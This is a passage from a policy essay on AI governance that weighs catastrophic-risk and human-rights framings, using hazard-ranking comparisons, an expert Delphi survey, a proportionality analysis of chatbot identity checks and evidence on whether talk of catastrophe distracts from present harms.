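Parliament can also give an institution new powers whenever a majority wants to, so the AI Security Institute's lack of them is a political decision as much as a legal fact. According to Westminster Brief, a minister told MPs that the government had taken powers in the Crime and Policing Act 2026 to bring unregulated chatbots under the law. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, declined in August to rule out legislation on testing models before release. The following month, Figueiredo reported in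 *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) that the government was open to narrower measures against national security risks. Jonathan Reynolds rejected compulsory independent testing in December, although the government had the same legal ability to propose a bill as on the earlier occasions.

### Choice, expertise and events

Legal mandates explain the schemes' limits much better than they explain the schemes' priorities. They explain why the Council of Europe does not address defence, partly why the EU excludes national security, and why nobody can get compensation from a testing institute. Within those limits, most of the bodies could have given more attention to the harms they left to others.

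Expertise probably explains some of the continuity. Both institutes were already testing for hacking and biological risks before ministers renamed them, and people who can build a simulated company network for a model to attack may know little about indirect discrimination. But a government that wanted its testers to study bias could hire people who knew how. HUDERIA, by contrast, lacks a test of how much a model would help an attacker, although nothing in the Statute forbids the Council of Europe to add one.

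Events better explain when governments acted. ChatGPT, Grok's sexual images and Claude Mythos each came shortly before new measures, but the voluntary reviews that followed Mythos were only one of the responses American officials considered.

Political choice is easiest to see where neither legal powers nor events explain a change. In early 2025, the British institute dropped its work on bias and US federal agencies lost their specific duty to correct discrimination, although no event had shown that biased systems were doing less harm.

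## Where the two framings compete

The two framings compete only where acting on one makes it harder to act on the other. Giving one more weight does not necessarily do this. British ministers gave security more weight in 2025, for example, without changing anyone's legal rights. But officials short of time or money might have to choose which hazard to deal with first, and a measure against catastrophe might intrude on people's rights. Talk of catastrophe might also draw attention and funding away from people whom AI is already harming.

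### Two hazards, ranked three ways

In a hypothetical comparison, one hazard is a benefits tool that is almost certain to wrongly accuse 20,000 people of fraud every year. The other is an AI-assisted attack that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening in any year and would kill a million people, so its expected toll is 100 deaths a year.

An official who ranks hazards by expected loss must compare 20,000 false accusations with 100 deaths. The two are equal if 200 false accusations are as bad as one death. If each person who dies loses 40 years of life, one false accusation is then as bad as losing 73 days of life. The tool is the bigger problem only for someone who thinks a false accusation is worse than that.

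Pricing both harms shows which is larger, but the result depends on the prices chosen. If a ministry values preventing a death at €3 million, the attack is an expected loss of €300 million a year. After its childcare benefits scandal, the Dutch government offered at least €30,000 to each parent it had wronged. At that rate the tool costs €600 million a year, twice as much as the attack. If most of the accused got their money back within a week, €500 each might be fairer, and the tool would cost €10 million a year.

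A statutory casualty threshold removes the need to compare the two harms. Under SB 53, which requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in one incident, or $1 billion in property damage, the attack could qualify but the tool could not, even if it accused 20 million people. The threshold also doesn't account for frequency. A hazard certain to kill 40 people in each of five separate incidents a year would fall below it, despite causing twice as many expected deaths as the attack.

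The severity-first rule of human rights practice also ranks the attack first. Death is graver than a false accusation and cannot be remedied, and the attack would affect a million people rather than 20,000. Because probability is secondary under this rule, an assessor who applied it literally would still rank the attack first if its chance were one in ten billion a year, equivalent to one expected death every 10,000 years.

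| Method | Which hazard comes first | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | The tool, if a false accusation is worse than 1/200 of a death; otherwise the attack | The exchange rate between the harms |
| Statutory casualty threshold | The attack; the tool does not count | Deaths in a single incident |
| Severity first | The attack, with the tool second | Scale, scope and whether anyone can remedy the harm |

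The human rights rule and the catastrophe statute rank the same hazard first. Ranking by expected loss, a method that belongs to neither framing, may put a different hazard first.

The statute drops the tool from consideration, whereas the severity rule keeps it on the list. Human rights law also attaches a different kind of duty to each hazard. The welfare authority is itself accusing innocent people, so it is breaching its duty to respect their rights, and it could not defend itself by pointing out that an attack would be worse. Preventing an attack by someone else falls under the duty to protect, which requires only reasonable measures.

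The ranking matters most when both hazards compete for the same money, but their size is then a poor guide to where to spend it. Suppose €10 million would either improve the tool enough to spare 18,000 people a year from accusation or cut the chance of an attack by a tenth, preventing 10 expected deaths. The official would then be choosing between preventing 1,800 accusations and preventing one death, so the case for fixing the tool would be nine times stronger than in the original comparison. A cheaper way to prevent attacks could just as easily shift the comparison toward preventing attacks.

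### What 272 experts put first

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the most ambitious attempt to put both kinds of harm on one scale. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland led the survey, which asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 AI risks. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. Experts rated severity only for risks they said they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one.

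In a survey by the research group MIT FutureTech, experts divided 100 percentage points for each risk among five levels of harm that might occur by 2030, from negligible to catastrophic. The researchers defined the levels across ten areas, including physical harm, financial loss, unequal treatment, human rights, democratic norms and privacy. A harm was catastrophic if it killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion, but also if it produced a total surveillance state or global oppression. If a risk could cause several types of harm, experts used the level of the most severe one.

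The five risks with the highest average severity were:

| Risk | Average severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe, current practices | Chance of catastrophe, with practical safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics (unsafe racing) | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
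| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | Between 5% and 10% |

Experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe under current practices. Even with safeguards, they gave every risk, including discrimination and loss of privacy, at least a 5% chance. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) points out that the percentages shouldn't be added together because the risks overlap.

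The survey has no separate ranking for harm to rights, but two of the top risks would rank high under either framing. Weapons threaten the right to life on the largest scale. Power centralisation means that whoever controls powerful AI gathers wealth and influence at everyone else's expense, which threatens equality and self-government and could end in permanent authoritarian rule. When all the experts named their top three concerns, it came second with 23.5%, behind weapons and cyberattacks with 26.8%. SB 53 would not count power centralisation, since a company or a government can gather power without killing anyone or destroying property.

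The common scale does not treat all kinds of harm equally. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that its levels may not match across areas, and that irreversible authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. The financial level, by comparison, is too low. At $3 million per death, $100 billion is equivalent to about 33,000 deaths, so an expensive cyberattack could count as catastrophic while doing a small fraction of the harm of a million deaths. Some of the high percentages may therefore reflect financial losses more than loss of life or rights.

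One expert who rated discrimination estimated that biased decisions in recruitment, insurance and lending cost more than $2 billion a year, a loss that counts as "severe" in the financial column. Because the rule is to use the highest level in any column, an expert could give discrimination a high score for its financial cost alone, without deciding how bad it is to treat people unequally.

Averages distort the comparison in another way. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* explains that average severity is the sum of each level, from 1 to 5, multiplied by its probability. The invented benefits tool would be at level 3, for major rights violations affecting thousands of people, and would score about 3. The invented attack would be at level 4, which covers up to a million deaths, but a 1 in 10,000 chance of it would score only 1.0003. The tool would rank far above the attack, reversing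 the severity-first ranking, because the scale adds only one point when the death toll rises from 99 to a million.

The probabilities are also open to doubt. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do, and that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried. But the last round ended before Claude Mythos showed how well a model could attack computer networks, so some estimates might be higher today. The survey is better evidence that experts worry about both kinds of harm than it is of differences between risks of a few hundredths of a point. It also did not cover which risks would be cheapest to reduce, which an official with €10 million to spend would most need to know.

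### Safety measures that burden rights

Governments and companies can make misuse harder by checking who uses a model, watching what people ask it, testing it in secret and restricting the publication of its weights. All of these can burden rights:

- An identity check may deter a dissident, or a woman hiding from a violent partner, from asking for help.
- Monitoring exposes conversations about illness, debt or sex to a company's staff and software.
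- Classified tests, such as the benchmark under Executive Order 14409, hide evidence. Someone harmed by a model could not find out whether officials had known about the danger.
- Limits on publishing weights restrict developers' freedom of expression and make it harder for outside researchers to examine a model for bias.

Privacy rules can hinder safety work in turn. In December 2020, a change in EU law extended confidentiality rules to online messages, and Facebook stopped scanning private messages in the EU for child sexual abuse material. Reports from the EU fell by more than half before legislators passed a temporary exception in 2021. Those rules concern messages between people, but data protection law can similarly hinder safety work on chatbots because it limits how long companies keep personal data. If a company deleted conversations after 30 days, a user could spread questions about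 a pathogen over six months without anyone seeing the pattern.

Keeping everything would not solve the problem, because dangerous users are so rare. Suppose 100 million people use a chatbot and 100 of them want to build a weapon. A filter that catches 90% of those 100 and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else would flag 90 dangerous users and about 100,000 harmless ones. That is more than 1,100 false alarms for every real one, compared with about two for the fraud tool in the HUDERIA example. The harmless users would include biology students, novelists and worried parents, and the filter might make more mistakes in some languages than in others. The filter would be much like the benefits tool, and a company running it would need to ask the same questions about errors, unequal treatment and appeals.

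### An identity check under the proportionality test

The legal test for limits on rights, which covers legality, legitimate aim, necessity and proportionality, can help show when a measure of this kind goes too far. The test binds states and applies to private companies only indirectly, through data protection law and their responsibility to respect rights, but it is still a good way to examine what companies do.

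In June 2026, Anthropic announced that it might ask some users of its Claude chatbot for a scan of a passport or driving licence, a selfie and a template of their facial geometry. According to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026), the change was due to take effect on 8 July. A company spokesperson said the change applied to a small number of people whose accounts Anthropic had flagged but not banned, and would let them appeal. The company said it would collect the data to manage accounts, enforce its terms, and investigate fraud and security problems.

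*Legality* is the weakest part of the case for the measure. Anthropic published the policy and told users about it four weeks in advance, but the policy applies in "certain circumstances", which gives users little idea of what might lead to a check. *什么！ChatGPT也要刷脸实名认证了？*, an article from the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes wider triggers than the spokesperson did, including the use of particular features. In the EU, a company that identifies people by their faces usually needs their explicit consent, and consent is doubtful if refusing means losing the account.

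*Legitimate aim.* Preventing fraud and protecting security are both legitimate aims, and so is keeping children away from a service meant for adults.

Whether an identity check is necessary depends on why Anthropic flagged the account. If the company thinks a user is a child, a passport settles the question. If it flagged her for asking how a virus spreads, a passport would identify her without showing why she asked. A member of staff who read the conversation and asked about her work would learn more about her intent while collecting less personal data. An identity check could still stop a banned user from returning under a new name, though a determined criminal could use stolen documents or run a model on his own computer.

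On proportionality, the check affects few people and gives them a chance to appeal, so in one respect it improves access to a remedy. But people cannot change their faces if their data leaks, and some, including many refugees, have no suitable document. SC Media reports that users had already criticised Persona, which carries out the checks, over how long it keeps data.

On these facts, the measure is easy to defend for age checks, provided the company deletes the facial data quickly. It is harder to defend as a response to suspicious questions unless users can also appeal without giving a face scan. A rule requiring every user to submit a scan would probably fail the test because it would burden millions of people to find a few.

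OpenAI's check on developers fits its purpose better. According to Wallstreetcn, since April 2025 organisations that want to build on OpenAI's advanced models have had to verify themselves with a physical identity document, and each document can verify only one organisation every 90 days. OpenAI says this prevents unsafe use while keeping the models available to developers. The check burdens developers who want the most capable models, but not people who only chat with the service.

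The proportionality test lets a company or a government reduce the conflict between safety and privacy by changing the details of a measure, such as what triggers it and how long the data are kept. The test does not remove the conflict, and careful lawyers could disagree about the Anthropic check.

### The claim that catastrophe is a distraction

In 2023 the editors of the journal *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The researchers Alex Hanna and Emily Bender argued in *Scientific American* that the public should focus on the real harm AI causes and ignore the "hype" about the end of humanity. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) cites many similar articles, including a warning in the *Guardian* just before the Bletchley summit. Critics often add that the focus on distant dangers suits technology companies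 because it draws attention away from what their products do now.

*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues from the position of poorer countries that existential risk is a concern of wealthy groups in the global North, who try to minimise future suffering while overlooking people who are already suffering. Its examples of present harm include misinformation in Kenya that predates large language models.

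People who say that "present harms" need more attention do not all mean the same harms. A House of Lords committee said that exaggerated fears about threats to human existence must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues, but the near-term risks it listed were cyberattacks, child sexual exploitation material, terrorist content and disinformation. These are mostly security problems, and a government could follow the committee's advice without doing anything for a benefit claimant.

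*Big bang, low bar* criticises the *Nature* editorial on the grounds that a hypothetical danger can still deserve attention. As its title suggests, the worse an outcome would be, the less likely it needs to be to deserve attention. This is a good answer to the view that catastrophe is too speculative to discuss, but it does not answer the complaint about distraction, because a danger can deserve attention and still receive too much.

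*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) partly tests whether the distraction happens. Hoes and Gilardi ran three survey experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in total, and registered their hypotheses in advance. Study 1 had 3,000 participants in the United States, Study 2 had 1,500 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain, and Study 3 had 4,800 in the United States.

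Three groups of participants each read five news headlines with short introductions. One group read about AI's existential risks, another about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third about benefits. A control group read nothing. Participants then rated what AI could cause, how likely that was, and how serious the impact would be. If headlines about existential risks distract people from immediate harms, the group that read them should rate those harms lower than the control group did.

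| Effect of existential headlines on ratings of | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 (p < 0.01) | – | +0.25 (p = 0.01) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 (p < 0.01) | – | +0.12 (p = 0.22) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | – | +0.36 (p = 0.37) | +0.07 (p = 0.71) |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | – | −0.42 (p = 0.051) | +0.11 (p = 0.67) |

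The p-values measure how easily chance alone could produce an effect at least as large as the one observed. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted them because they tested many hypotheses. The headlines made people take existential risk more seriously, although the effect was weaker in Study 3, which used a ten-point scale. The only result that supports the distraction claim comes from Study 2, where readers rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, a difference that just missed the usual threshold for significance. The larger Study 3 did not reproduce the drop. Every group in Study 3 thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

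The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people forget about bias. They cannot rule out a small effect, or one that builds up over years of news coverage. They are weaker evidence about agencies, because a participant can rate two risks highly without having to choose between them, while a minister with a fixed budget cannot fund everything. No official took part in an official role, and no institution's priorities were at stake.

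*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, nevertheless concludes from the study that the distraction claim "simply is not true", which goes beyond the evidence. Hoes says more cautiously in a University of Zurich statement that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" reduce alertness to present problems.

### Attention and money inside governments

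The evidence about governments is less reassuring. TechTarget, a technology trade publication, compares the MIT survey with recent policy and finds that security risks often get immediate attention while fairness, accountability and concentrated power are left for later. Its main example is Executive Order 14409, which followed a cybersecurity scare. TechTarget suggests that security threats fit existing institutions better and are easier to assign. A hacked power station clearly falls to a particular ministry, but a biased hiring tool could concern a developer, an employer and several regulators. Two of the five people TechTarget quotes work for firms that sell AI governance or security services, so they have an interest in this conclusion. However, the changes in London and Washington in 2025 are consistent with it.

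Officials may attend to security first because they know how to organise security work, and they might do so even if nobody mentioned extinction. The closest case to direct competition between the two framings is the third draft of the EU's Code of Practice. It made assessing discrimination risks optional, but its stated reason was that other laws dealt with discrimination better.

Britain appears to spend several times as much on testing the most capable AI models as on its whole equality regulator. If Transformer is right that the $15 million budget of the AI Security Institute's American counterpart is about a sixth of the institute's own, the institute gets around $90 million a year, or nearly £70 million. It has some unusual costs, such as computing power and engineers whom AI companies also want to hire, but the Equality and Human Rights Commission had only about £17 million in 2023–24,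 roughly a quarter as much, to cover every kind of discrimination, from wheelchair access to equal pay.

Ministers probably did not cut the commission's budget to pay for the institute. The commission started with about £70 million in 2007, and ministers had cut most of that by 2016, seven years before the institute existed. The data protection regulator, which has about a thousand staff, hardly competes with the institute for tax money, because most of its funding for data protection work comes from fees that organisations pay.

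In the United States, by contrast, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal law against discrimination at work, had $455 million in 2024, about thirty times the testing centre's funding. Yet in 2025 the president told federal agencies to give indirect discrimination low priority. Even a well-funded rights regulator can neglect indirect discrimination if the government wants it to.

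### The case for joint coalitions

People who fear catastrophe and people who defend rights often need the same things from the same organisations. In the MIT survey, experts judged users and the general public most vulnerable to AI risks, and gave developers of general-purpose models and governments the most responsibility for addressing them. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the findings, concludes that voluntary action by developers needs to be backed by rules and enforcement. A power to demand access to a model would help evaluators test for bias as much as for knowledge about pathogens. Incident reports, protection for whistleblowers and a duty to keep records would also help both groups.

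Sharing these powers would also save money. Much of the work of testing a model is negotiating access, building a secure laboratory and hiring people who understand the system. Once a government has paid for that, it can also test the model on simulated benefit claims or job applications at little extra cost.

Campaigners on catastrophic risk have a further reason to cooperate, because the public responds better to harms close to home. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern about AI rises when the message is about lost jobs, damaged relationships or mental health. They argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting mobilisation, partly because people avoid thinking about death. Several of them work for organisations that campaign on AI, so they have practical experience of the problem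 but also an interest in what the research concludes. If they are right, a campaign for a law on dangerous models would gain support by including protections for workers and benefit claimants.

Concentrated power may be the most natural subject for a joint campaign. Saeri and colleagues cite an argument that ordinary people have influence partly because states and companies need their work and consent. As AI replaces human labour, strikes, boycotts and votes may become less effective. A trade unionist could see this as a threat to workers' rights, and someone worried about loss of control could see it as a slow route to catastrophe. Both could support competition law and limits on what one company may own.

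Such coalitions have already formed, as when groups from both sides signed the letter about the EU's Code in March 2025. They would find it harder to agree on methods. A privacy group that wanted access for independent testers might refuse to support identity checks or monitoring conversations, while a group that feared engineered pandemics might think both essential. The partners could settle some of these disputes in advance by agreeing that any such measure must pass the proportionality test.

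Rights groups also run a risk in joint proposals, because legislators who need a compromise can drop the part that has more opponents. Colorado's experience suggests that this would be the duty on discrimination. The groups could reduce that risk by asking for one testing duty that covers both discrimination and catastrophic harm, since legislators can delete a separate chapter on discrimination more easily than they can rewrite a shared definition. The partners who care most about catastrophe would then have to defend the whole definition, even when a narrower one would pass more quickly.
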